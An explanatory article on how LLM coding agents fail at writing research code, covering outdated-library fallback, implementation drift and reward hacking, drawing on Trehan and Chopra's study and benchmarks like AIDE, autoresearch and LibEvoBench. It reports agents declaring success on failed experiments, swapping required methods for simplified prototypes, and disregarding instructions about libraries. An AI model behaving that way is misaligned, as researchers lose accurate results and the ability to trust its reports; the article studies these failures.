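# How LLM coding agents fail at implementing research code: outdated libraries, implementation drift and reward hacking

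## Research code, coding agents and the study that linked these failures

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to read and write files, run commands and see the output. Programmers use coding agents for everyday software, and some researchers now also give them a paper or an idea and have them write the experiment that tests it. Agents fail at this in some typical ways. They use outdated libraries they learned in training, replace the requested method with a simpler one (implementation drift), or satisfy the check on their work without doing the work (reward hacking).

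Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, encountered outdated libraries, implementation drift and reward hacking in a single attempt to get a multi-agent learning experiment written as one Python file. They concluded that research code needs to be developed iteratively and that the agents writing it need internet access. Whether those conclusions follow depends a good deal on what research code is like and what a coding agent can know.

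### What makes research code different

Research code is code written to test a new or published method. Its specification, or what the programmer is told to build, is a paper or an idea. It covers the method, the baselines to compare it with, the data and sometimes the libraries.

The correct output of an ordinary program is usually known in advance. The developer of a web shop's checkout page knows what two ten-euro books should cost and can write a test for it. Nobody knows in advance what score a new training method should reach, because the code is written to find that out. Software testers call this the oracle problem, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) defines as the difficulty of obtaining a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. Two partial solutions are assertions, which check conditions that every correct output meets (such as a probability lying between 0 and 1),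 and differential testing, which runs two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. Neither helps much with a new method, because a program that implements the wrong method can still output valid probabilities, and a new idea has no second implementation to compare with.

Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found the oracle problem in many of them, along with requirements that stay unclear because the work is exploratory, and runs too long to allow many tests. Their literature stops at January 2013, but training neural networks also involves long runs. Developers often choose to write few tests, too. In *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (2025), research software engineers felt that many developers would find the full range of tests excessive, because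 so much research software is a prototype with a limited life. Many write only a few sample inputs and outputs.

When research code runs but scores poorly, the hypothesis may be false or the code may have a bug, which in machine learning may not produce an error. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) separates explicit bugs, which raise an error message, from silent ones, which let the program keep running but behave incorrectly. It also cites a finding that evaluation scores can vary by 3% to 7% between models trained with the same data and code, so a small shortfall may have neither cause. People also misjudge the cause of a poor result. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who believed they had to modify their physics model or develop new algorithms, but later discovered that the real problem was a small fault in the code.

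The specification may also leave out something that the method depends on. For *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 163 such gaps from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports by people who had tried to implement a paper. They made another 497 by altering one detail in a complete description. In one example, the description calls for a baseline of matching size but doesn't specify how many active parameters the baseline should have. They then asked 13 models to find the gap in each description. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 9.6% of the real gaps. When it was shown the gap, it asked for the right information 80.6% of the time.

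The scoring is strict. A model gets one diagnosis per description, and it must match the annotated gap, so some misses may be reasonable concerns about something else. But an agent that overlooks a gap will fill it with an assumption, which can produce code that runs without errors but implements a different method.

### The agent, its scaffold and its sources of knowledge

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The program around it sends a prompt containing the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file or running a script. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches a limit on time or length. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes this kind of agent as "a model plus a fixed control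 loop".

The scaffold is everything in the agent apart from the model: its prompts, its tools, any memory it keeps between steps, and the order in which it does things. One scaffold may have the model write a complete program in a single reply, while another has it write a piece, run it and read the error before going on. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count ReAct, which interleaves reasoning with actions, among the foundations of today's agents. They also warn that self-critique, search and memory improve exploration but do not guarantee that anything has independently checked a result.

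Scaffolds also make test results harder to interpret, because a score reported for a model is nearly always its score in a particular scaffold. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) argues that two papers can report different results for the same model on the same benchmark if they don't fully specify the program around the model.

Research code relies heavily on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A new version of a library may rename or remove a function, so a line that worked last year can raise an error today. A program's environment is everything it needs on the machine to run, including the programming language, specific library versions and the drivers for the graphics processors.

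Coding agents often fail to get research software running even when the code already exists. *DeployBench* (2026) tested five models, all in the same scaffold, on setting up 51 pieces of published research software from bare infrastructure. Pass rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, which *DeployBench* attributes to poor judgement of when the job was complete.

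An agent that writes code for these libraries draws on parametric knowledge and on information in its prompt. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. Anything newer has to come through the prompt, as user instructions, a file the agent opens, an error message or a web search result. If a library renamed a function after the cutoff, the model's parametric knowledge includes only the old name.

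Putting the new name in the prompt often solves this, but the model still retains the old name from training. It can write the old call even with the current documentation in its context, and Trehan and Chopra saw this happen repeatedly.

### The Trehan and Chopra study

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of Lossfunk, an AI research lab, wanted to know whether the reasoning models of the time could get from a research idea to a finished paper largely on their own, with very little scaffolding and only basic tools. They kept to machine learning because its experiments can run entirely on computers.

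The research team began with more than 135 papers from leading venues in three subfields: multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to act together; world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions; and AI safety. Their system generated new ideas by combining pairs of papers. The team narrowed these ideas to four with help from reviewer prompts and the researchers who wrote the source papers.

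Trehan and Chopra used six agent modules, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they picked mainly because it accepts very long prompts. The first module proposed an idea, and the second turned it into testable hypotheses. The third wrote the implementation plan, including a file of standing instructions for the coding agent. After the experiment, the fourth evaluated the output, the fifth decided what to revise if the experiment had failed, and the sixth outlined the paper. The modules shared one folder of files per idea and had four tools, for reading, writing and listing files and for searching the internet through an OpenAI model.

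Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the code using the models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It ran the experiments on Modal, a cloud service that rents out computing power.

Trehan and Chopra identified six failure modes in these attempts: a bias toward defaults from the training data, implementation drift under execution pressure, loss of memory and context over long tasks, overexcitement (declaring success despite obvious failure), insufficient domain intelligence, and weak scientific taste in experimental design. The first two are implementation failures. The next two partly concern implementation, because the coding agent forgot settings and misremembered its own functions as sessions grew longer, and sometimes reported that failed experiments had succeeded. The last two mainly concern choosing and planning experiments.

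Reward hacking is not on the list. Trehan and Chopra mention it when describing the one-file attempt, where they write of "reward hacking or implementation drift" almost as if the two were interchangeable. They are different failures, and the evidence for each is different.

| Label | Idea | Outcome | Main failure modes, according to Trehan and Chopra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Agents that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed during execution | Implementation drift; training-data bias |
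| WM-1 | Planning by tree search inside a world model that allows for chance | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift; weak scientific taste |
| WM-2 | Training a world model on what a vision-language model perceives, in place of raw pixels | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift; training-data bias |
| AS-1 | Spotting jailbreak prompts by the inconsistency of a model's answers | Paper accepted | Training-data bias; memory and context |

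Implementation drift occurred in all three failures but not in the success, while the bias toward training data occurred in the success as well. With only four ideas, this pattern may be chance, but it fits the details. In AS-1, the coding agent ran into the same outdated calls and failed imports as elsewhere and got past them, while in WM-1 it abandoned the tree search that was central to the idea.

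AS-1 was also an easier job. It tested whether jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model around its safety training, could be detected by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much their meanings varied. The method detected jailbreaks poorly, so the revision module changed the question to why it failed, and the paper reports that negative result. Trehan and Chopra's summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, points out that the work involved no training loops, so errors were "recoverable rather than fatal". They had picked AS-1 for its feasibility after seeing what went wrong with the earlier ideas. By then they had also changed the pipeline, for example by planning a set of hypotheses instead of one. These changes may have contributed to the success, but the easier task could also explain all of it.

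The venue was Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra report that it accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), gives 253 complete submissions out of 315. Three language models scored every paper from 1 to 6, and a human expert then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The AS-1 paper received 4, 6 and 4 from the models and 4 from the human, a borderline acceptance overall.

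The paper also passed a code audit, but an AI agent carried out the conference's code audits, according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page. Acceptance is therefore decent evidence that the paper reads as sound work, but weaker evidence that its code does what the paper describes.

Trehan and Chopra rated the AS-1 experiments as at least 95% the work of AI, but they selected the ideas, gave the system extra prompts during execution and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. A person, rather than the system, noticed that some of the AS-1 output was degenerate. Across the project, people chose to end most of the failed experiments and seldom sent them to the revision module.

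The researchers acknowledge that their study can establish little. It covered four ideas in three subfields. They identified the failure modes by qualitative observation and did not measure frequencies, so they cannot rank the modes by importance. They also cannot tell which design changes mattered, because they were aiming for a conference submission and ran no ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. They report one implementation run per idea, but their overview of the attempts lists two each for MARL-1 and AS-1. They released their prompts and selected outputs but not the complete system.

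That last limitation is common in this field. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% included code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The study also used older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from 2025, and Google and Anthropic have released several successors since. By September 2026, Ma and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A case study like this one can show that a failure exists and describe it in detail, but measuring how often current agents fail in the same way would require tests on newer models with far more than four tasks.

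## Asking for the whole implementation in one file

MARL-1, the card-game experiment, failed while Trehan and Chopra were using single-file generation, asking the model for a complete implementation in one source file. They thought the model failed because it was trying to "squeeze the complex implementation, all into one file". Requests like this usually come with other restrictions, which may also have contributed to the failure.

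Asking for one file can impose three other limits if the model has to deliver the whole program at once. The model writes the program in one pass, without going back to revise. The program has to fit within the model's maximum reply length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). And the model gets no feedback from running the code, because there is nothing to run until it has finished writing.

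Writing code in a single file and writing it without feedback don't have to go together. An agent can run and correct a single file for hours, and a model can write ten files in one reply without testing any of them. Splitting the code into modules should help if the single file caused the failure, but if the cause was the lack of feedback, splitting the code without testing it would not help.

### How AIDE searches for a better script

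Trehan and Chopra compare their approach to AIDE, an agent for machine learning engineering that also writes single-file programs. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe how it works. They treat the task as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of all possible scripts and h(s) the score that script s gets when it runs, such as its accuracy on data it was not trained on. AIDE looks for the script with the highest score:

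s* = arg max h(s), over all s in S

The score depends only on the script, not on how the agent arrived at it, so AIDE can evaluate each candidate separately and return to an earlier one at any time.

AIDE stores the candidates in a tree. Each node is a complete script with its score, and each branch is an attempt to improve the script it grows from. A fixed rule, written in ordinary code, decides what the language model does next:

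1. If the tree has too few initial solutions, the model drafts a new one. It outlines a brief plan and then writes a single-file Python program that carries it out.
2. If a script is broken and AIDE hasn't used up its attempts to repair it, the model gets the error log and debugs the script, while keeping its overall approach.
3. Otherwise the model improves a working script, usually the best one so far. It makes exactly one "atomic" change, such as switching to a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score comes from that change.

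AIDE runs the new script, records its score and applies the rule again. When the budget runs out, it returns the script with the best score. The model receives a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, along with a short preview of the data, but never the full history of the search.

So AIDE shares the single file with the Hanabi attempt, but it revises its scripts many times and gets feedback from every run.

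This works well in contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. In 16 contests with data in tables, AIDE running on GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of the human competitors on average. A person using ChatGPT with the same model beat 41%, and H2O, a conventional tool for automated machine learning, beat 35%. Jiang and colleagues ran that test on their own system. OpenAI has also tested AIDE on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle contests. With GPT-4o, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of them, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same model.

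The most relevant comparison is on the easier contests in MLE-bench, where OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of contests without AIDE and 36.4% with it. The share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. However, Jiang and colleagues don't describe how o1-preview worked when it ran alone. AIDE also adds more drafts, error logs, repeated revision and a rule for picking the best solution, and any of these could account for much of the gain.

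### Why a contest is easier to search than a research idea

A Kaggle contest has an agreed score, and competitors can use any method they like. If AIDE replaces a neural network with a simpler model that predicts better, it has met the contest's goal.

In a research project, the method is part of the specification. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of communicating helps agents cooperate, and gives the task to a search like AIDE's. If a script without the new method gets a higher score, the search will keep that script, even though it doesn't test the idea. AIDE's score could include a penalty for leaving out the method, but someone would then have to write a reliable check for the method, which is much harder than measuring accuracy.

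This kind of search also has difficulty with parts that depend on each other. A new training procedure may help only once the model's architecture and the data it collects have changed too. AIDE makes one change at a time and usually builds on the script with the best score, so if the new procedure lowers the score on its own, AIDE tends to abandon it before making the other two changes.

Some evidence of this comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. AIDE with o1-preview scored higher than human experts within six hours, partly because it could try many versions, but the humans later caught up. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE did worse when the codebase was large or when a single improvement took several steps. In one of those tasks, it kept making small local patches instead of finding a new strategy. These results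 are from 2024, and newer models may plan better across several changes, but the search rule would still favour the script with the highest score.

### The Hanabi attempt

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can only give each other limited hints, so good partners develop conventions about what a hint or a move implies. Two agents that trained together may share conventions that a new partner doesn't understand.

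The idea behind MARL-1 was to train agents that could work out an unfamiliar partner's conventions during play and adapt their own. It built on a method in which agents send messages through their actions, using a fixed mapping from actions to meanings. The new agents would learn to adjust that mapping for each partner. Testing this required code for the game, partners with different mappings (the plan suggested conservative, aggressive and random ones), and an agent with separate components for playing and for adapting to partners. It also required a training procedure covering many partners, a baseline, and two measures of communication introduced with the idea, the Protocol Divergence Score and the Information Flow Rate.

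A high score in Hanabi wouldn't show that the agents had adapted their communication, because they could also get one by relying less on conventions. The researchers whose paper the system had drawn on also had doubts about the idea. They said the system had misread their suggestion for future work, which was to choose a mapping based on public observations or the task, not on entirely new partners. They still thought a test could yield useful insights, and they approved of Hanabi and the chosen baseline as starting points.

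Trehan and Chopra had reduced the project to a single key hypothesis, but they still told the model to write a complete implementation in one Python file. They ran this twice. In the first file they quote, the model noted that the code focused on clarity and the main research mechanics, and that "it is not expected to reach impressive Hanabi scores in this short reference prototype". In the second, it described the code as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation of the plan" (an MVP, or minimum viable product, is a bare first version) and added that "all hard compute is guarded behind the --fast flag".

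A flag is an option the user adds when starting a program. A flag named --fast would normally select a quick, reduced run, but the note could also mean that the expensive training only happens when the user adds the flag. Either way, the model had separated the expensive training from the rest of the program, although the experiment depended on it. The first file has a similar problem. If all the agents play Hanabi badly, comparing those that adapt with those that don't is a poor test of the idea.

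Trehan and Chopra count this as reward hacking or drift, although the model labelled the code in both files as only a prototype. They do not report how long the files were or how close they came to the model's output limit, and their account of MARL-1 does not name the model that wrote them. Claude Code generally wrote the project's experiments, but Trehan and Chopra also criticise relying on "zero-shot LLM responses generated upstream in the workflow", meaning answers a model gives without trying anything out first. An earlier module, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, may therefore have contributed some of the code.

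It is also unclear how much feedback the model had. In the same attempt, it responded to errors by switching back to an outdated Hanabi library, so it must have seen the results of some runs. But it may have written the two notes before those runs. The attempt only loosely fits single-file generation, and it's hard to tell which restrictions applied when the model decided to write a prototype.

### Where a single file works

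Other projects have used a single file without this problem. In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gave coding agents a small language model to improve overnight. The agent may edit only train.py, which contains the entire model, the optimiser and the training loop. It must not edit a second file, which prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the instructions in a third file.

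The agent changes train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it didn't see in training, so lower is better. If the number improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. At five minutes each, it can run about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy chose a single file because it "keeps the scope manageable and diffs reviewable" (a diff is a list of the lines that changed). An analyst named this combination of one file, one measurable goal and a fixed time limit for each experiment "the Karpathy Loop" (Fortune, 2026).

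*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup more systematically. The researchers compared agents that edit the code with classical algorithms that only tune 14 of its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers repeated every run three times.

| Method | Average best bits per byte (lower is better) |
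|---|---|
| Starting script | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-0.8B, editing code | 0.9910 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, the best classical algorithm | 0.9768 |

The larger models clearly improved the script, even though they had to work in one file. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent returned a complete new train.py on each trial, in a reply of at most 16,384 tokens. So a limit on reply length is not a problem if the program is small enough.

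The model still has to be good enough to write the file. Qwen3.5-0.8B made almost no progress, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to produce valid code in 87% to 94% of its trials. When Flash-Lite only had to choose values for the 14 settings, it did about as well as Qwen3.5-0.8B.

However, improving train.py is much easier than implementing the Hanabi idea, because the agent starts with a working script and can choose its own method. An algorithm that adjusts 14 settings did as well as Opus 4.6, which could rewrite anything in the file, so much of the available improvement may have come from tuning. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses an adapted version of the same file, reports that simple trial and error gets stuck once the agent has tried the obvious hyperparameter changes. These experiments show that an agent can work well in one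 file, but not that it can build a complicated new method there.

### Reproducing a known method in one file

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to testing that. It is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3, and each record has its own training script.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned these records into 19 tasks. The agent gets the script behind one record and has to match the speed of the next. In most versions of the task, it also gets hints about what the human participants changed, as pseudocode, a description in plain language or a short paper. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

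(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took 10 minutes, the new one took 8 and the agent's script takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup.

Zhao and colleagues used an extended version of AIDE's search, so the agent could run its script, read the results and try again. The agent edited an existing file instead of writing a new one. It had an agreed score and, when given hints, a description of a method known to work. The agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Trehan and Chopra also used, as well as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

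The single file can't explain this, because the human participants had fitted the same improvements into a single script. The agents could also make more than one pass and had plenty of feedback. They seem to have had trouble with the implementation itself, although some of the changes were hardware-specific optimisations that may have been harder to write than typical research code.

Agents have improved a lot on the speedrun since then. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of time. The agents could change the optimiser, the schedules, the initialisation and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs, Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares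 18 models with a stronger human record of 2,600 steps. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record.

These newer results make it risky to assume that current agents would fail the 2025 benchmark. But they don't replace the benchmark, because the agents were free to find any improvement within those limits, while Zhao and colleagues' hints specified a particular one. Implementing a specified improvement is closer to what a researcher wants when testing an idea.

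### Which restriction caused the problem?

In all four setups below, the agent writes its code in a single file, but the setups differ in other ways that could affect the outcome.

| Setup | Starting point | Can the agent run and revise the code? | How is success measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi attempt | An idea and a plan | To some extent, but unclear when | No single agreed score | Two self-described prototypes |
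| AIDE on Kaggle | An empty script | Yes | Contest score | Better than about half of human competitors |
| Autoresearch | A working script | Yes | Bits per byte after five minutes | Larger models improve the script |
| Speedrun benchmark, with hints | A working script and a described change | Yes | Time to reach a fixed accuracy | 2025 agents struggle |

The single file is the least likely cause. AIDE and autoresearch both get good results with a single file, and AIDE does so even when it starts from nothing. The single file could still contribute indirectly, because a project with many parts needs a long file, and a model that has to rewrite the whole file for each correction may run out of space.

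The output limit is a plausible cause, but the evidence is weak. Trehan and Chopra mention "limited output length" as one of the conditions under which their agents simplified complex code, and the notes in the Hanabi files describe short, quick versions. But a model may write a short prototype well below its output limit because its training data contained many short examples. Comparing the length of the two files with the model's maximum output would help distinguish these explanations.

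The evidence against working in one pass without feedback is better. O1-preview won almost five times as many medals with AIDE, which lets the model run its code and revise it. But because AIDE provides both together, we can't tell whether a second attempt would help without an error message, or how much of the gain comes from choosing the best of many scripts. Separating these effects would require giving the same model the same research idea several times and changing one restriction at a time, which none of these studies did.

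Feedback might not have fixed the Hanabi experiment either. A simplified prototype can run without errors, so nothing would prompt the model to add the missing parts unless a person or a test checked for them.

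## Falling back on remembered libraries

Setup was also a problem in the Hanabi attempt, where the agent kept returning to a library that failed, even after Trehan and Chopra told it to use another. They saw similar behaviour with cloud commands, datasets and a machine learning framework, and attributed all of it to a bias toward training data.

Library fallback means using a remembered library, version or function call instead of the one the task needs or the instructions name. Research code is especially vulnerable because it often relies on specialised libraries that few people use, and a model's training data will contain fewer examples of these than of popular alternatives.

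### What counts as library fallback

An agent can use old or broken software for several reasons, and they call for different fixes.

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmaintained package | Its developers have stopped fixing and updating it | The Hanabi library that the agent preferred |
| Deprecated function | The developers advise against using it and may remove it later | A call that still runs but prints a warning |
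| Anachronistic call | It is correct for some version of the library, but not the one in use | A call with a parameter that a later version renamed |
| Invented package or version | Nobody has ever published it | A version number that looks plausible but doesn't exist |
| Old version pinned on purpose | A researcher chose it to reproduce an earlier result | Running code from a 2020 paper with libraries from 2020 |

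A deprecated function usually causes nothing worse than a warning, but calling it becomes anachronistic once the developers remove it.

A model can make up a package name instead of remembering an old one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* that this also creates a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent.

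"Always use the latest version" is a poor rule for research code because some specifications call for old versions. Someone reproducing a result from 2020, for example, may need the original libraries because newer ones could change the outcome. An agent that upgrades the specified versions without asking has departed from its instructions.

### The Hanabi loop

DeepMind's hanabi-learning-env is a software version of the card game Hanabi for training agents. Trehan and Chopra describe it as the canonical library for this purpose but say its developers no longer maintain it. They instructed the coding agent to search for the most recent version, but it skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2 of DeepMind's library.

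It then got into a loop:

1. The agent installs hanabi-learning-env, and the setup fails.
2. The researchers tell it to use a different library, and it changes the import.
3. The program stops with an error that has nothing to do with the import.
4. The agent attributes the error to the new library and changes the import back.

At the end of each round, the original error is still there and the program once again depends on a library that doesn't work.

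The agent misdiagnoses the failure. When a program fails, an unfamiliar line is a natural first suspect. If nearly all the Hanabi programs in a model's training data import hanabi-learning-env, any other import will look unfamiliar, so the agent may misidentify the one line that the researchers had corrected as the cause. Trehan and Chopra also attribute the mistake to the training data, but they didn't test this.

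The agent may instead have forgotten the instruction, as it forgot other settings in long sessions. To tell the two explanations apart, someone could repeat the instruction just before each repair and see whether the agent still reverts.

Trehan and Chopra similarly stopped mentioning specific libraries during planning, and gave the agent library instructions and documentation when it was about to write the code. After an error, the agent still often blamed the imports and went back to the versions it remembered, insisting that they were right. This makes forgetting the instructions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they may be far back in the session by the time an error occurs.

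The loop also shows that feedback can make code worse if the agent can't work out what an error message is about. The agent had a correct import, but it responded to a real error message by undoing that import. It could have avoided this by running a script that only imports the new library and starts a game. If that script runs without problems, the import is not the cause of the error.

### Cloud commands, datasets and frameworks

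Claude Code made a similar mistake with Modal, the cloud service that ran the experiments. It consistently used an outdated mount command to give the program access to files on the researchers' own computers, even though it had updated documentation and instructions in its planning files. Trehan and Chopra do not specify whether the command was deprecated but still accepted by Modal, or no longer accepted.

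Claude Code also tended to use local file paths when it should have used Modal's storage, a mistake that has little to do with library versions. Most programs read files from the computer they run on, so a local path looks normal even in one that will run elsewhere.

In the jailbreak project, AS-1, the agent didn't check which fields the HarmBench dataset contained. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse them, and its contextual prompts have a separate field for the context. The agent loaded a standard prompt column and a standard response column, leaving out the context.

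An error like this can be harder to notice than a failed import. If the passage is missing from a request to summarise "the passage above", the request is still valid text, so the program can send it to a model and record an answer. The experiment then measures the response to a different prompt from the intended one. In AS-1, the agent ignored the field only at first, and the project recovered.

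The baseline for WM-2, the world-model project, is the hardest case to classify. The project needed a version of Dreamer, a method for training an agent inside a world model. The original Dreamer code uses TensorFlow. The prompt mentioned "modern ML practices", and the agent rewrote the baseline in PyTorch, another neural-network framework.

Here the agent seems to have chosen PyTorch because it is extremely common in machine learning code. It can't have been choosing whatever is oldest, because it moved away from the older code. A preference for common choices could also explain the Hanabi library and the standard dataset columns, and it produces outdated code when the common choice is old.

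Trehan and Chopra present the rewrite as another case of an agent overriding its instructions, but the evidence is weaker here because their prompt asked for modern practices, which a human programmer might also have taken to mean PyTorch. Rewriting the code was still a bad choice for a baseline. Researchers can check their setup against published code's known results, but they have to validate a rewrite themselves, and this one introduced faults that spoiled the comparison.

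### What models remember about library versions

This preference may come from how models are trained. Their training data contains programs written for many versions of the same library, and training adjusts a single set of parameters to predict all of them without keeping the versions separate. If a function has changed, the model may have seen both forms, and often more of the older one because programmers have had longer to use it.

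*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle this mixture. Its roughly 125,000 test items cover 29 versions of PyTorch and two libraries for numerical and scientific computing, NumPy and SciPy.

To choose the versions, the researchers examined roughly 70,000 files in which GitHub projects list the libraries they need. The projects used versions from nearly the entire history of each library, including many that were several years old. A model that could use only the latest version of a library would therefore make mistakes in a lot of real code.

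They then compared the official documentation for each version with the installed package to find which functions existed and what parameters they took. They classed a function as stable if it stayed the same in every version they covered, and as evolving if it appeared, disappeared or changed its parameters. Depending on the library, evolving functions made up 33% to 71% of the total.

The models had three kinds of task:

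- Fill in a missing function call in real code from GitHub.
- Name a function from a description of what it does.
- Write out the full list of parameters that a function takes in a particular version.

Cipollone and colleagues sort the answers into four classes. A hypothetical example shows how the classes differ. A library loads spreadsheets with a function called load_table, which its developers rename read_table in version 2. The model has to fill in the call that loads a spreadsheet in a program that uses version 2.

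| Class | Meaning | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The function that the code needs, in the version it uses | read_table |
| Invalid | A function that exists in this version but is not the one the code needs | write_table |
| Anachronistic | A function that exists only in another version | load_table |
| Unknown | A function that does not appear in any version covered | fetch_spreadsheet |

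Parameters get the same labels, except "invalid". Earlier work, including *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), measured deprecated calls in code completion but didn't distinguish between answers from another library version and answers the model had made up.

All 13 models did worse on evolving functions. These are the average scores for the best model from each company, plus GPT-5.5:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Difference | Overall score |
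|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The overall score starts from the harmonic mean of the stable score S and the evolving score E:

2SE / (S + E)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for poor knowledge of evolving functions by doing well on stable ones. Cipollone and colleagues average it across versions. They then subtract half the standard deviation of E across versions, which penalises uneven knowledge, and half the rate of anachronistic answers. For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean is about 89, and the two penalties subtract 2 points and 1 point.

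Cipollone and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 score 5 to 10 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones, but the gap varies a lot by task. When listing the parameters of SciPy functions, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on stable functions and 80.1 on evolving ones. When completing NumPy code, however, several weaker models did better on evolving functions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 72.3 on these and 65.9 on stable ones.

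The difference also grows toward the newest versions. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, it rises from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest, and for GPT-5.1 from 7.5 to 24.8.

This happens partly because the newest versions came out after some models' training data ended, but that can't be the full explanation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have knowledge cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, and they still do worse on evolving functions, especially in newer versions. Among models whose cutoffs fall within the period covered, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and another 8.3 points after it.

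Cipollone and colleagues think the decline depends on how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. Their comparison of three Qwen3.5 models, which differ in size but share their training data, supports this. The larger models scored higher, but all three declined at almost the same rate from old versions to new. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't measure how much code for each version the training data contained.

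### Why naming the version made little difference

In the code completion task, Cipollone and colleagues added information to the prompt in stages. The prompt first contained only the code around the missing call. They then added a short description of the function, and after that the library's version.

The description improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that documentation substantially helps, but the description only summarized the function's purpose, such as "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform" for SciPy's ifht function. They had removed the function's name, its parameters and any mention of versions.

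So the improvement shows that models choose a better function when they know what the missing call is supposed to do. It doesn't measure how much they'd gain from documentation with the current name and parameters, which an agent would look up after a call failed.

Adding the version then produced no measurable improvement. A model that kept separate knowledge of each version should be able to use this information, so the result fits the idea that training blends knowledge of different versions.

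But there may have been few version errors for the version number to correct. In this task, only 0.4% of GPT-5.5's answers for evolving PyTorch functions were anachronistic, while 5.1% were invalid and 3.7% were unknown. Some of the invalid answers may still be version errors, because a model that hasn't learned a new function can use an older one that still exists, and the benchmark counts that as invalid. Cipollone and colleagues suspect that models regularly fall back on popular functions that work in most versions.

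The benchmark accepts only the function that the original programmer used, so it may reject working code that uses another function to do the same job. This makes the accuracy figures somewhat too low, including those for stable functions.

When models had to list every parameter of functions that had changed, roughly 4% to 14% of the parameters they gave were anachronistic, compared with less than 3% in ordinary calls. An ordinary call usually sets only a few parameters and leaves the rest at their defaults, so a model can write a working call without remembering the whole list.

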